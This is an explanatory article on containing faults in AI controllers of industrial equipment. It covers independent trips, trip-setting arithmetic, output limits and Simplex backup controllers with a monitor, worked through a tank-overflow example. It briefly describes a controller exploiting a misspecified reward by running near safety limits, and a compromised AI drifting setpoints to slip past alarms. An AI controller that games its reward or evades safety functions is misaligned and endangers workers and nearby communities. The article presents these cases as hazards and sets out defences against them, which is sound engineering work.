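# Safety barriers and containment of failures in AI-enabled control systems

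## Control systems, unsafe states and safety barriers

In an AI-enabled control system, a learned model chooses some or all of the commands sent to physical equipment. A learned model is a program that gets its behaviour from training on data, rather than following rules an engineer wrote. The equipment may be a distillation column, a drilling rig, an aircraft or a car, and engineers call it the equipment under control. The control function that runs the learned model is the AI controller.

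An AI controller will eventually issue a bad command, which may put the equipment into an unsafe state, meaning a condition that will lead to harm unless something intervenes. Designers can try to make the controller so reliable that this almost never happens, and then prove that it is. Or they can assume it will happen occasionally and add barriers, which are separate means of detecting the unsafe state and stopping it from causing harm. Many barriers work by bringing the equipment to a safe state, in which it can remain without unacceptable risk. Standstill is often a safe state for a chemical plant, but not for an aircraft in flight.

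Oil companies and chemical manufacturers put barriers around ordinary control software long before anyone used neural networks to control equipment, because ordinary software also fails. Most methods for containing an AI controller come from that practice, but it is still unclear how well the practice works for a controller that nobody can read line by line.

### The control loop

A basic control system is a loop with four parts. A sensor measures something about the equipment. A controller compares the measurement with the desired value, called the setpoint, and works out a command. An actuator, such as a valve or a motor, carries out the command. The equipment responds, the sensor measures the response, and the cycle repeats, often several times a second. The classic controller is a short formula that gives a stronger correction the further the measurement is from the setpoint. An engineer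 can use the formula to work out the command for any input.

Take a storage tank for a flammable liquid, with vertical walls and an area of 50 m². The liquid runs over the rim at a height of 10 m. A level sensor reports the height, and an AI controller opens and closes the inlet valve so as to keep the tank well stocked while customers draw from it. The greatest net inflow, meaning what comes in less what goes out, is 0.5 m³/s. The level *h* then rises at

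d*h*/d*t* = net inflow / area = 0.5 / 50 = 0.01 m/s,

which is a metre every 100 seconds. Even an empty tank could overflow in just under 17 minutes. The hazard is the overflow itself: the liquid spreads over the ground and gives off vapour, and the vapour needs only a spark. But the unsafe state begins earlier. Once the level is high and the AI controller goes on holding the inlet open, a spill will follow unless something else closes it.

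### From advice to direct commands

A learned model can enter this loop at several points, and the choice determines what stands between a bad output and the valve.

In the mildest arrangement, the model only gives advice. Evonik, a German chemical company, works this way at its plants in Marl and Antwerp. Its engineers simulated more than a million operating scenarios with physical models of the process, then trained fast machine-learning models to reproduce the results. Operators see a recommended operating point on a dashboard and decide whether to use it. The company reports about 6 per cent lower specific steam consumption in the first applications. BIC Magazine's *TotalEnergies pilots control room AI* describes a different kind of advisory system at the Port Arthur refinery in Texas, where a Honeywell product is designed to predict trouble in a coking unit before the ordinary alarms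 go off. By the time of the article, it had forecast five potential events, on average 12 minutes ahead. That much warning is useful, but five events are too few to show how often the system misses one.

In more tightly integrated systems, the model's output becomes the setpoint of a conventional controller without an operator copying it across. Evonik is developing automatic transfer of its model's results to the plant control systems, according to Chemical Processing's *Evonik Applies AI Models to Live C4 Plant Operations*. In drilling, a closed-loop system from Halliburton and Sekal has delivered a well for Equinor on the Norwegian shelf, adjusting drilling parameters in real time, as World Oil's *Halliburton, Sekal deliver world’s first automated on-bottom drilling system for Equinor* (2025) reports. The crew's job changes in the same way whether the model is learned or based on physics.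 JPT's *Drilling automation*, by engineers from SLB and KOC, describes people who have moved from direct control to supervision and step in when necessary.

In the most direct arrangement, the model itself adjusts the valves. An AI system has run a crude distillation unit at the ENEOS refinery in Kawasaki continuously since January 2024. The unit has 930 sensors, and the system monitors 24 key operating factors and adjusts 13 valves at once, according to Preferred Networks' *ENEOS and PFN Begin World’s First AI-Based Autonomous Operation* (2024). ENEOS's *Automatic plant operation by Artificial Intelligence (AI)* also describes AI operation of a butadiene extraction unit at the same site, and cites the shrinking number of experienced operators as one motive. Other plants use reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error to maximise a numerical reward. Yokogawa (2023)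 announced the formal adoption of such a controller for a distillation column after a field test of almost a year. Yokogawa (2025) reported that several such controllers were running acid gas removal at Aramco's Fadhili gas plant in Saudi Arabia, with 10 to 15 per cent less amine and steam.

These figures come from the companies that build or run the systems, and the detailed evaluation at Fadhili is still under way. They also measure efficiency and stability, not safety. The steps Yokogawa took at Fadhili are more informative. It trained and checked the models in a simulator first. Its engineers then connected them to the existing production control system so that the plant's existing safety functions would still apply. A safety function is an automatic or manual action, separate from normal control, that brings the equipment to a safe state.

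Equinor (2026) says that it mainly applies "traditional" machine learning to operational data, which has little to do with chatbots. It puts the value of AI in its industrial processes at 130 million dollars for 2025. For the Norwegian petroleum sector more generally, *AI on the fast track*, from the safety regulator Havtil (the Norwegian Ocean Industry Authority), describes an expected sequence in which advisory uses come in the short term and control functions such as lifting and well control come later. Autonomy is expected first where little can go wrong, as in underwater inspection vehicles.

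An operator who follows bad advice opens the same valve, so the sequence is not a scale of danger with advice at the harmless end. *“State of the art” for responsible use of artificial intelligence* (Markussen, van der Meulen et al., 2024), a study that the assurance company DNV carried out for Havtil, points out that a model can also do damage from well outside the loop. If a learned model schedules maintenance, necessary work may be missed. If its data are used to justify testing equipment less often, a dangerous hidden fault goes undetected for longer.

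### The barrier principle

Norwegian offshore regulation assumes that failures and accident situations will arise from time to time, however safely a company designs and operates its installation, and that barriers must be in place when they do. *Principles for barrier management in the petroleum industry* (2017), a memorandum from the Petroleum Safety Authority (PSA, now Havtil), states this premise most fully and supports it with a list of accidents. They include the loss of the Alexander L. Kielland in 1980, which killed 123 people, and the Deepwater Horizon blowout in 2010, which killed 11. In each accident on the list, the original design proved inadequate, and the barriers had failed, were insufficient or did not exist.

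According to Markussen and colleagues, many of the regulations rest on the rule that the failure of one component or system, or a single mistake, must not lead to unacceptable consequences. Independent barriers must stop the failure or mistake from becoming an accident. The idea is older than the Norwegian regulations. Nuclear engineers call it defence in depth, a term from military planning. They arrange layers of protection in sequence and design each one on the assumption that the layers before it have failed.

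When the rule is applied to an AI controller, the controller counts as one component. It is enough to show that the controller's failure alone cannot cause a disaster, without showing that it will never fail.

The memorandum distinguishes a barrier function, which is the task to be done, from the barrier elements that carry it out. After a gas leak, for example, the function might be "reduce pressure in the leaking segment". PSA recognises three kinds of element. Push buttons, detection logic and relief valves are technical elements. If a control room operator has to start the pressure relief by hand, the operator is an organisational element and the operator's actions are operational elements. A barrier that looks like hardware on a drawing therefore often depends on a person. PSA normally prefers passive barriers, such as a firewall, to those that need activating, and automatic activation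 to manual, although people cope better with situations that no designer foresaw.

PSA also objects in its memorandum that many people in the industry call anything that helps prevent an accident a barrier. A written procedure is useful, but it is not a barrier element. An element must have a specific role in the barrier function, and it must be possible to set a performance requirement for it and check that the requirement is met.

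### The bow-tie diagram for an AI system

Safety engineers commonly draw barriers in a bow-tie diagram. A single unwanted event is at the center, with the threats that could cause it on the left and its possible consequences on the right. Barriers are drawn across the lines that connect these to the event. Those on the left keep a threat from causing the event, and those on the right keep the event from becoming an accident, or limit the damage.

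Markussen and colleagues drew a bow-tie diagram for AI systems. The knot is an unsafe operational condition, in which the AI-based system has delivered data or a command that makes the situation dangerous. The table lists the threats they identified, with an invented example of each for the tank.

| Threat | How it produces a bad command | In the tank |
|---|---|---|
| Inadequate training | The model meets a situation that its training data lacked or misrepresented | Customers always drew liquid during deliveries in the training data; one day they stop |
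| Drift | Conditions change after training | A worn inlet valve closes more slowly than it used to |
| Bad data | Measurements are wrong, incomplete or out of date | The level sensor reads a metre too low |
| Overfitting | The model has learned the noise in its training data as well as the pattern | Valve commands follow quirks of last year's delivery schedule |
| Human–AI interaction | Operator and system work at cross purposes | The operator believes the AI controller will end a delivery that it is not handling |
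| Software faults | The application or the operating system under it contains an error | The program freezes and leaves the valve open |
| Hardware faults | A component fails, or heat or radiation disturbs it | An overheated processor corrupts the command |
| Attacks | Someone tampers with the model, its data or its communications | An intruder feeds the controller a false level |

Software faults, hardware faults and attacks threaten any control computer. One that uses machine learning can also suffer from gaps in training, drift and overfitting, and the training gaps are probably the hardest to close. A plant operates normally nearly all the time, so it produces plenty of data about normal operation and very little about faults and accidents. Ringstad, Fernandes and Ludvigsen (2025), writing from within Equinor, make the same observation in *Artificial Intelligence and Major Accident Risk*.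 Evonik's million simulated scenarios are one answer, since a simulator can reproduce states that the real plant has never been in. However, it covers only the states that engineers thought to simulate, and its accuracy in those states is limited by its physics model.

Ringstad and colleagues add a cause that the table leaves out, the choice of reward. Suppose the designers of the tank controller reward it for keeping as much liquid in stock as possible and forget to penalise high levels. Even with perfect data and flawless software, the controller will learn to run the tank close to the rim because the designers specified the wrong reward.

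On the left side of the bow-tie, Markussen and colleagues place regular testing of the model, continuous checks on incoming data quality, real-time performance monitoring, and protection against intruders. A second tool that computes the same result in a different way can expose a wrong answer. The model can attach a measure of uncertainty to each output. The company can also limit the AI to advice and leave critical decisions to people. By PSA's stricter standard, some of these look more like good engineering of the controller than barriers. Regular testing is the clearest example, because it may make bad commands rarer but does not stop one that occurs between tests.

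The right side contains the measures that act once the situation is unsafe. An operator can override the AI, a separate control function can take over, or a safety function can shut the process down. If these measures fail, keeping people away from the process and having firefighting equipment can still limit the harm.

AI can also be part of the safety barriers. Ringstad and colleagues describe one application that shuts equipment down in an accident scenario, and others that look for early signs of degradation in technical barriers or help operators handle many alarms at once. Markussen and colleagues do not expect AI to be used in dedicated safety functions in the near future, because the standards for software in these functions are very strict and the logic is simple enough not to need AI.

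### Why an AI controller can fail silently

Manual override, independent control and shutdown all depend on someone or something first detecting the unsafe state, and the AI controller may give no sign of it.

An alarm sounds when a value passes a limit that an engineer programmed in advance. Control software can raise alarms for failures that its designers anticipated, such as a dead sensor or a lost connection. When a learned model operates outside its training, the software detects no failure, because the model still takes in numbers and produces a number as usual. In the tank example, customers stop drawing liquid during a delivery, a situation absent from the AI controller's training, and the controller leaves the inlet 60 per cent open. This is an ordinary valve position and breaks no rule in the software. An implementation error can stay hidden in the same way.

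A level alarm with its own working sensor will detect the problem. But suppose the alarm shares a sensor with the AI controller, the sensor reads a metre too low, and the alarm limit is 9.5 m. The liquid reaches the rim when the display shows 9.0 m. The tank then overflows without triggering the alarm, because the controller, the alarm and the operator's screen all use the same low reading. Markussen and colleagues warn of this pattern, in which bad data cause errors in the software and mislead the people supervising it at the same time.

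An uncertainty estimate helps somewhat, since low confidence in an unfamiliar situation can warn the operator. But the AI system also produces the estimate, which can be wrong for the same reasons as the command. Markussen and colleagues conclude that barriers can work regardless of the cause only if detection does not depend on the system that contains the AI and comes early enough for the barrier to act. They expect this to be the main difficulty in many uses of AI, especially where people have to do the detecting. They add that automation without AI has the same problem, and that AI can make it worse.

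### Four strategies for software that may fail

Engineers cannot test their way out of this. The possible combinations and sequences of inputs to a control program are usually far too many to try, so a program can pass every test, run for years without trouble, and still hold a fault that the right circumstances will expose. Markussen and colleagues describe four strategies that industries already use against that risk:

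1. Independent control functions keep the equipment in a safe state when the normal control function fails and a complete stop would itself be dangerous, as with the system that holds a floating drilling rig in position.
2. Independent safety functions, which have authority over the control functions, shut the process down, either automatically when a measurement crosses a set limit or when an operator triggers them.
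3. Operational restrictions, such as keeping people out of the area during a crane lift, reduce the harm if a failure escalates anyway.
4. Control functions built to high integrity go through such strict specification, development and checking that their developers can justify relying on them continuously.

Norway's offshore and maritime industries combine independent control, independent safety functions and operational restrictions, all of which allow for occasional failures of a control function. Aviation, railways and car manufacturing often have to build the control function itself to high integrity, because no outside barrier could sufficiently reduce the risk from its worst failure. This is by far the most demanding approach, and suppliers usually need to spread its cost over many identical systems. Markussen and colleagues consider the barrier strategies far easier for AI in many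 cases, since high integrity would require demonstrating that the AI solution is safe in isolation. However, they see increasing automation as a complication, because it is making control functions that once seemed uncritical into ones that have to work all the time.

The tank is an easier case. Closing the inlet leaves it in a safe state, so it needs no second controller to keep it running. A separate level sensor with its own shut-off valve can serve as an independent safety function, and a ban on people and ignition sources around the tank during filling is an operational restriction. With these in place, the owner must show that the separate sensor will register the rising level whatever the AI controller is doing, and that the valve can close before the liquid, rising one centimetre per second, reaches the rim. The owner does not have to prove that the AI controller will never overfill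 the tank.

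## Detecting an unsafe state and shutting the process down

On 23 October 2009, petrol overflowed from a storage tank at the Caribbean Petroleum terminal in Bayamón, Puerto Rico, and the vapour exploded. The US Chemical Safety Board (CSB) reports in *Caribbean Petroleum Tank Terminal Explosion and Multiple Tank Fires* (2015) that the terminal had no redundant or independent safeguard against overfilling. Its main system for measuring the tank level had failed. According to ISHN's *CSB wraps up investigation into 2009 blast at petroleum facility*, the Board concluded that an independent high-level alarm could still have alerted the operators. An automatic system can shut off or divert the flow without the operators having to act.

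The accident did not involve AI, but a tank under an AI controller also needs a second way to detect that the level is too high and a second way to stop the inflow.

### From sensor to shut-off valve

Engineers call the automatic version a safety instrumented system. It consists of sensors, logic solvers and final elements, according to Honeywell's *Safety Life Cycle Per IEC ISA 61511* (2017), which takes the definition from IEC 61511, the international standard for such systems in the process industry. At the tank, a separate sensor measures the level, a logic solver compares the reading with a fixed limit, and the final element, a shut-off valve in the inlet pipe, stops the flow. A trip is the automatic activation of this chain when the level crosses the limit.

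*Safety and environmental standards for fuel storage sites* (Process Safety Leadership Group, 2009), written after the Buncefield fuel depot explosion of 2005, gives detailed advice on such chains for British petrol tanks. It shows a trip sensor that is independent of all other instruments on the tank, and favours one that reports the level continuously over a switch that changes state only at the limit. A switch can stick unnoticed for years, but the logic can continually compare a continuous sensor's readings with those of another sensor. If the AI controller's sensor reads 8.0 m while the trip sensor reads 9.0 m, an alarm can report the discrepancy long before the tank is full.

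The logic solver may be a relay or a special safety computer. At the tank it makes only one comparison, so an engineer can check all of its behaviour.

One sensor may not be enough. Designers can install several and let the logic solver vote on their readings. They write the voting rule as "2oo3", for example, meaning that two out of three sensors must exceed the limit before the valve closes. The choice of rule affects both missed trips and unnecessary ones:

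| Voting rule | If one sensor sticks at a low reading | If one sensor wrongly reads high |
|---|---|---|
| 1oo1 | The trip fails | Unnecessary trip |
| 1oo2 | The other sensor still trips the valve | Unnecessary trip |
| 2oo2 | The trip fails | No trip |
| 2oo3 | The other two still trip the valve | No trip |

Two out of three is the only rule in the table that tolerates either fault, but it needs a third sensor. Voting does not help if all the sensors fail from the same cause or if a valve sticks. The Process Safety Leadership Group therefore duplicates the valve as well as the sensor in its worked example of a duplicated system.

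The usual final element for a tank is a fail-closed valve. Air pressure or electric power holds it open against a spring, and the logic solver trips it by cutting that supply, so a power failure or a broken air line also closes it. An electric valve that stays where it is when the power fails needs a backup power supply. Stopping the supply pump can also work, provided gravity does not keep feeding liquid through it too quickly. For a motor or an electric heater, the final element is often a circuit breaker.

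The trip can override the AI controller because of how the pipes and wires are arranged. The shut-off valve sits in series with the control valve, so liquid flows only when both are open, and the AI controller has no connection to the shut-off valve. Once the shut-off valve closes, the AI controller cannot add liquid to the tank, even if it commands its own valve to open fully. *Why Protecting the AI Is Not the Same as Protecting the Process* (Koelemij, 2026), an essay by a process automation specialist, extends this separation to software, with the recommendation that AI systems should not be able to change trip settings or shutdown logic, or suppress or bypass a safety function.

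After a trip, the valve should stay shut until somebody resets it. The Process Safety Leadership Group rules out automatic reset. With automatic reset, the valve would reopen once customers had drawn the level below the limit, and a faulty controller would fill the tank to the limit again. The group also advises against overrides during filling. A site that cannot avoid one should assess the risk first, set a time limit, name who may authorise the override and report it at every shift change.

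### Detection that does not depend on the AI

The automatic trip meets the condition that Markussen and colleagues set for barriers, because its detection is completely independent of the AI controller's software. The separate level sensor detects when the level reaches 9.70 m, whether the AI controller has met an unfamiliar situation, received false data or crashed.

According to Koelemij, the physical reason is that a process's physical and chemical state determines whether it stays stable or runs away, whatever caused the disturbance. A runaway reaction can take the same course after an operator's mistake as after an AI system's bad decision. The designer of a trip therefore does not need a complete list of the ways a learned model can fail. This is the main reason a method developed for ordinary software can also be applied to a controller whose workings nobody can interpret.

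An AI system can be designed to watch for trouble and give up control when it finds some, but this self-check is likely to fail when it is needed. Mascherona, Puisa and colleagues (2025) analysed the hazards of this arrangement for nuclear plants in *Automation criterion for Small Modular Reactors*. They call the conditions for handing over control fallback triggers, and one example is a breach of a safety margin. In their analysis, the machine may fail to watch for the triggers, watch for the wrong ones, misread them, stop watching too early or request help too late. The underlying causes include failed sensors, overheated hardware and gaps in the training data, any of which could also have produced the bad command that the self-check is meant to catch. The analysis contains no failure rates, so it shows that these failures are possible but not how common they are.

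If a model only gives advice, the ordinary control system can detect an unsafe state, because its sensors and alarms are technically separate from the model. However, bad advice may lead to an unsafe state for which the control system has no alarm. Detection then depends on how well the operator understands the process.

Introducing AI can require a better safety system. Markussen and colleagues think a company may have to switch to fully automatic shutdown, with other types of sensor and more advanced logic, on equipment that operators have so far shut down by hand. A company that budgets only for the AI controller may therefore underestimate the cost of the project.

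### When a few measurements are enough

Measuring the level is enough to detect an overflow hazard, because the level alone determines whether liquid runs over the rim, and the limit is the same every day. For many pressure vessels, measuring pressure and temperature is enough. Together, such limits describe the safe operating envelope, the range of conditions in which the equipment is safe. According to Markussen and colleagues, if a few measured values describe that envelope sufficiently, a company may be able to argue that using AI for control does not make the equipment less safe. The trip will act whenever the AI drives a value out of the safe range.

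This argument fails if the envelope leaves something out. Sometimes no sensor measures the dangerous quantity directly. The *Revamps 2025 Issue* (2025) of the refining magazine PTQ describes trips that protect steam pipework from overheating when the supply of cooling spray water fails. The design limit applies to the temperature of the pipe metal, which does not exactly follow the steam temperature. Engineers used a dynamic simulation to predict how both temperatures change after the water fails, so the safety of the trip setting depends partly on the quality of the simulation.

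Drilling crews commonly infer that oil or gas is entering the well when more drilling fluid returns to the surface than the pumps send down. A small inflow is easy to confuse with normal variation. A crane's load cell detects an overload but not a person standing under the hook.

The safe limit for one variable can also depend on another. A temperature that is harmless at low pressure may be dangerous at high pressure, so separate trip settings for temperature and pressure will either permit some dangerous combinations or forbid many safe ones. Engineers can instead calculate a safe set, the combinations of values from which the equipment can still stay out of danger.

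Slow drift is harder to deal with. Suppose that the AI controller usually keeps the tank at 7 m, but over several months lets the typical level rise to 9 m. Each adjustment looks reasonable and none causes a trip. If customers stop drawing while the inlet is fully open, the level now reaches the trip setting of 9.70 m in 70 seconds instead of 270. The trip still works, but most of the time for an alarm and an operator's response is gone. Koelemij warns that an attacker could use a compromised AI system to cause such drift deliberately, through small changes to setpoints, alarm priorities and maintenance dates. Each change would be plausible, but together they would bring the plant closer to an accident. He cites no case in which this has happened.

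Small deviations are difficult to detect when equipment runs close to its limits. If the normal level is 9.6 m and the sensor can be wrong by 5 cm, a trip at 9.70 m leaves little room to distinguish normal operation from the start of an overflow. Markussen and colleagues expect the lack of independent detection to restrict where companies can introduce AI safely, and they urge the industry to explore automatic detection of unsafe conditions that AI causes.

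### Checking the command or checking the equipment

A monitor can check the AI controller's commands or the equipment's actual behaviour. Checking the commands can give an earlier warning. Suppose the level is 8.0 m, customers have stopped drawing, and the AI controller holds the inlet 60 per cent open. If flow is proportional to the opening, the net inflow is 0.3 m³/s and the level rises by 0.6 cm per second. Using a simple physical model, the monitor can calculate at once that the level will reach 9.70 m in about 280 seconds, whereas the trip sensor gives no signal until the level gets there.

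But the model also relies on data, so if the outflow meter wrongly shows that customers are still drawing, the model's output will support the AI controller's 60 per cent position. Checking the command also misses faults further along the chain, such as a control valve that sticks open after receiving a correct command to close. And when the AI controller's command conflicts with the model's output, it is not obvious which is right. A company that introduced AI because it finds better commands than the old method should expect the commands to differ.

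Checking the equipment catches both the stuck valve and the bad command, because both raise the level. But it detects problems later and covers only what the sensors measure. It also fails if the monitor uses the same bad data as the AI controller, so Markussen and colleagues warn against relying on process measurements alone. Some problems don't show up in measurements at first. If a maintenance date is badly chosen, for example, the pressure and temperature stay normal until the neglected part breaks, whereas a second planning tool might have flagged the date.

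For the tank, the sensible choice is to use the independent level trip as the barrier and the physical model for early warning. The model can then reduce how often the trip has to act, and an error in the model does not disable the trip.

### Calculating the trip setting

A trip must act early enough to complete the shutdown before the harm occurs. The process safety time is the time from the start of a dangerous deviation to the harmful event if nothing intervenes. If customers stop drawing when the level is 8 m and the inlet is fully open, the liquid reaches the rim in 200 seconds, which is the process safety time.

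Definitions differ on when timing begins. In *Specifying SIF Response Time*, Dearden (2022) counts from when the process reaches the trip point, because the start of the deviation may be impossible to determine. According to Kenexis' *Functional Safety Podcast* (2025), the committee responsible for IEC 61511 discussed the term at a meeting in late 2024, and the standard requires a stated response time for every safety function. The important interval for the designer is between the trip point and the harm, which PTQ calls the key parameter for designing any particular safety function.

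At the tank, the level rises by 0.01 m/s at the greatest net inflow. After the liquid reaches the trip point, three things use up the remaining height:

- The sensor and logic solver take 10 seconds to react, during which the level rises by 0.01 × 10 = 0.10 m.
- The valve takes 30 seconds to close. If the flow falls in a straight line from full to zero, the average rate is half the maximum, and the level rises by ½ × 0.01 × 30 = 0.15 m.
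- The sensor may read up to 0.05 m too low, so the true level at the trip may be 0.05 m higher than the setting.

The highest permissible setting is therefore

*h*(trip) = 10 − 0.10 − 0.15 − 0.05 = 9.70 m.

The trip must be set at or below 9.70 m. At exactly 9.70 m, the liquid would stop level with the rim in the worst case, leaving no room for waves or thermal expansion. The Process Safety Leadership Group notes that both may need an extra allowance. Designers sometimes have to measure down from a level below the rim. In one of the group's examples, they measure from half a metre below the top of the tank, because a floating roof would strike an internal beam when the liquid reached that level.

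The calculation uses the greatest net inflow, although the AI controller would normally be closing its own valve by then. PTQ states that a safety function must work without relying on favourable control action. The designer should therefore assume that an AI controller will give the worst command that the equipment can physically carry out.

The 9.70 m setting depends on how the valve closes. From that level, the liquid would reach the rim in 30 seconds at full flow, but the whole response takes 40 seconds. The setting is adequate only because the valve restricts the flow while it closes, and some valves let most of the flow through until they are nearly shut. Under Dearden's stricter condition, which makes no allowance for partial closure, the combined response time of the sensor, logic solver and final element must be less than the time from trip point to harm, minus any delay due to error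 in the trip setting. At the tank, the error of 0.05 m corresponds to 5 seconds, so the trip point must be more than 45 seconds from the rim, or below 9.55 m.

Valves also slow down with age, as deposits build up and seals wear. Cenosco's *Verifying SIF response time*, a software supplier's handbook, notes that the valve typically limits the response time because large valves can take a long time to close. Many engineers allow for ageing with a rule of thumb that the response should take less than half the available time. Dearden finds the rule arbitrary, and calculates that it allows the response time to grow by about 7 per cent a year, compounded over ten years. He would keep that figure as the default for equipment exposed to fouling, and suggests 2 per cent for valves in clean service. He offers both figures for lack of better ones, and says that experience with the actual equipment should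 replace them.

After ten years at 2 per cent a year, the tank's valve would take about 37 seconds to close, and the highest setting would drop to 9.66 m. At 7 per cent, the valve would take 60 seconds. The table compares the results.

| Assumption about the response | Highest trip setting |
|---|---|
| New valve, flow falls steadily as it closes | 9.70 m |
| New valve, full flow until it is completely shut | 9.55 m |
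| Valve has slowed to 60 seconds, flow falls steadily | 9.55 m |
| Response may take at most half the time from trip to rim | 9.15 m |

The first and last rows differ by 55 cm of height, or 27.5 m³ of storage that the owner cannot use. A faster valve would recover some of that storage, but abrupt closure causes a pressure surge in the pipe. The Process Safety Leadership Group warns that such surges can damage pipelines and the flexible hoses between ship and shore, so designers cannot shorten the 30 seconds at will.

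The group's examples involve tanks that fill much more slowly. One tank is 20 m high and takes in up to 1,200 m³ an hour, which raises its level by up to 4 cm a minute. The group allows two minutes between the trip and a complete stop, including time to close another valve remotely if the trip does not work. The level can rise 8 cm in that time, so the trip is set at 19.92 m. A separate alarm is set 20 cm lower, which gives the control system and the operator five minutes to end the delivery before the level reaches the trip.

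In the AI-controlled tank, the level rises 15 times faster. An alarm at 9.5 m would leave 20 seconds before the trip, and five minutes' warning would require an alarm at 6.7 m. An operator cannot reliably prevent this overflow by hand, at least at full flow, so the protection has to be automatic.

### Measures that need no detection

Some measures do not need software to detect a problem, because they are in place before anything goes wrong or respond directly to a physical force. They are particularly useful when the unsafe state is hard to measure.

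One such measure is a hard limit on the AI controller's commands. Schöning, Riechmann and Pfisterer (2022) propose a design of this kind in *AI for Closed-Loop Control Systems*. A conventional controller calculates the command, and the AI may adjust it only within a fixed range, usually the same amount up or down. They argue that engineers can evaluate and test this arrangement because the AI's maximum influence is known in advance, whereas a purely neural-network controller has too many possible behaviours to test. The paper does not test the design on a real process.

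Commands within a narrow range can still be dangerous. Suppose the AI may change the tank's inlet opening by up to 5 percentage points. When the tank is full enough, the conventional controller commands zero, but the AI can still hold the valve 5 per cent open. With no outflow, that lets in 0.025 m³/s and raises the level by 3 cm a minute. Starting from 9 m, the tank overflows in about 33 minutes, compared with 100 seconds if the valve were fully open. The limit delays the overflow but does not prevent it. Forbidding the AI from increasing the opening above a certain tank level would be better, although the limit would then depend on a level measurement again.

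Designers can limit the speed of a change as well as its size. This protects equipment that sudden changes can damage, such as long pipes full of liquid. For the tank, it makes sense to limit how fast the AI controller may open the valve, but a strict limit on how fast it may close the valve could make an overflow more likely.

A limit inside the AI program can fail together with the program, so it belongs in a separate controller or in the equipment itself. A plate with a small hole, fitted in the inlet pipe, restricts the flow whatever the software does. If the plate halves the maximum net inflow, the level rises half as far during detection and valve closure, and the highest trip setting rises from 9.70 m to about 9.82 m. But deliveries take up to twice as long.

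A relief valve protects equipment from excessive pressure mechanically, without any software. A spring holds the valve shut until the fluid pushes harder than the spring, and then the valve opens and lets fluid out. The valve must be large enough for the worst flow that the AI controller can cause, and the fluid must have somewhere safe to go. A relief valve responds only to pressure, so it would not stop liquid from overflowing the tank.

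Operational restrictions need no detection either. Markussen and colleagues think they are often the easiest way to reduce the risk to people, and expect them to be highly relevant for AI. At the tank, the ban on people and ignition sources has to be in force throughout every delivery, because there may be no warning and so no time to clear the area. The ban does not prevent the spill, and the vapour may drift past the fence. ISHN reports that in the Caribbean Petroleum case, the Board was concerned that weak protection against overfilling put nearby communities at risk as well as workers.

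### Unnecessary trips

A trip is worth the disruption if it prevents an accident, but many trips prevent nothing. At the tank, an unnecessary trip interrupts a delivery and may block the flow from a ship without warning. In a continuous process, it can stop production for hours or days, and restarting is itself hazardous. Frequent trips also tempt people to raise the trip limit or override the trip function, which does more harm than the lost production.

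Two-out-of-three voting helps prevent unnecessary shutdowns caused by a faulty sensor, and a time delay can help prevent those caused by a brief peak in the measurement. In the steam example from PTQ, crossing a lower limit starts a timer, and crossing a higher limit trips the process immediately. A peak that stays below the higher limit and ends before the timer runs out does not cause a shutdown. The delay uses up part of the time available to respond, so the designer has to include it when calculating the trip setting. At the tank, ten more seconds of delay would lower the highest possible setting from 9.70 m to 9.60 m.

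An AI controller can cause a different kind of unnecessary trip by operating close to the limit because doing so increases its reward. If the tank's controller were rewarded only for stock, it would keep the level just below the trip point. Markussen and colleagues therefore consider it important to train the AI not to challenge the limits that activate the safety functions. For example, the designers could subtract from the reward for every second the level is above 9.2 m and deduct a large amount for each trip. They should also include the trip in the training simulator. Otherwise the AI controller will first encounter a closed shut-off valve on the real tank, where its commands will suddenly have no effect and its behaviour will be hard to predict.

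This training matters for safety as well as for production. Engineers use the term "demand" for each occasion when a barrier has to act, and no barrier works on every demand. Suppose the tank's trip fails once in 100 demands. If the AI controller causes one demand a year, the tank will overflow about once a century. If the controller comes to rely on the trip to end its deliveries and causes one demand a week, the tank will overflow about once every two years. The owner can detect this pattern by counting trips and high-level alarms, and should investigate a rising count even if the valve has closed every time.

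## Backup controllers for processes that cannot simply be stopped

Closing the inlet makes the tank safe, but many machines can't be made safe by shutting something off. An aircraft in flight still has to be flown when its normal controller fails. Many floating drilling rigs use dynamic positioning, in which a computer runs the thrusters to hold the rig over the well against wind, waves and current. If the thrusters stop, the rig drifts while pipes still connect it to the seabed. A ballast system keeps a rig level by pumping water in and out of tanks. If it stops halfway through a transfer, the rig may stay tilted while the weather gets worse.

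Markussen and colleagues list dynamic positioning and ballasting among the operations that need an independent control function to take over. A backup controller, which is simpler than the AI controller and has been verified by engineers, does this when the AI controller loses control of the equipment.

The backup controller also needs a safe state to bring the system to. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) gives several examples. A car or a helicopter can come to rest in a safe place. A fixed-wing aircraft can circle in clear airspace, and a spacecraft can enter an orbit that keeps it away from other objects. The aircraft can circle only until its fuel runs low, so its backup controller only provides time for somebody to solve the problem.

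### The Simplex architecture

The usual way to connect an AI controller to a backup is the Simplex architecture, which was already 20 years old when *A Component-Based Simplex Architecture for High-Assurance Cyber-Physical Systems* (2017) extended it to systems with many components. It has four parts:

- The primary controller proposes a command. It can be a learned model, complicated conventional software or a human pilot, and nobody has to verify it fully.
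- The backup controller continuously calculates a safe command, so that one is always ready.
- The monitor checks whether the equipment is about to cross a safety limit.
- The switch sends one of the two commands to the actuators.

Engineers call the general approach run-time assurance because the check happens while the equipment is running. ASTM F3269, a standard for unmanned aircraft, describes such an architecture and allows it to include several backup controllers. For example, one might keep the aircraft from hitting the ground, and another might keep it from hitting other aircraft.

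The monitor uses no information about how the primary controller works internally. According to Hobbs and colleagues, engineers therefore don't have to repeat the safety verification when they change the primary controller, and verification gets no harder as that controller grows more complex. This is a great advantage with a learned model, which may be retrained many times. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) recommends Simplex because full verification of realistic learned systems is not yet possible. But Hobbs and colleagues warn that engineers still need some confidence in the primary controller, even with run-time assurance.

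To see how the parts work together, take a 50 kg spacecraft that is approaching another one to inspect it. Its thruster produces 0.5 newtons, so it can change the speed by 0.01 m/s every second. The mass and thrust come from a simulation by Hobbs and colleagues. The other figures are invented, and the calculation ignores the effects of orbital motion. Switching everything off would cause a collision, because the spacecraft would coast into its target. The backup controller applies full reverse thrust instead. One control cycle lasts a second:

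1. The sensors report a distance of 50 m and a closing speed of 0.99 m/s.
2. The AI controller commands full thrust towards the target.
3. The monitor predicts the result of that command. After one second, the spacecraft would be 49.005 m away and closing at 1.00 m/s.
4. The monitor calculates whether the backup controller could still stop the spacecraft from there. At full reverse thrust, the stopping distance from speed *v* is *v*² / (2 × 0.01), which comes to 50 m. That is about a metre too far.
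5. The switch discards the AI controller's command and sends the backup controller's. A second later, the spacecraft is 49.015 m away and closing at 0.98 m/s, and it needs 48.02 m to stop.

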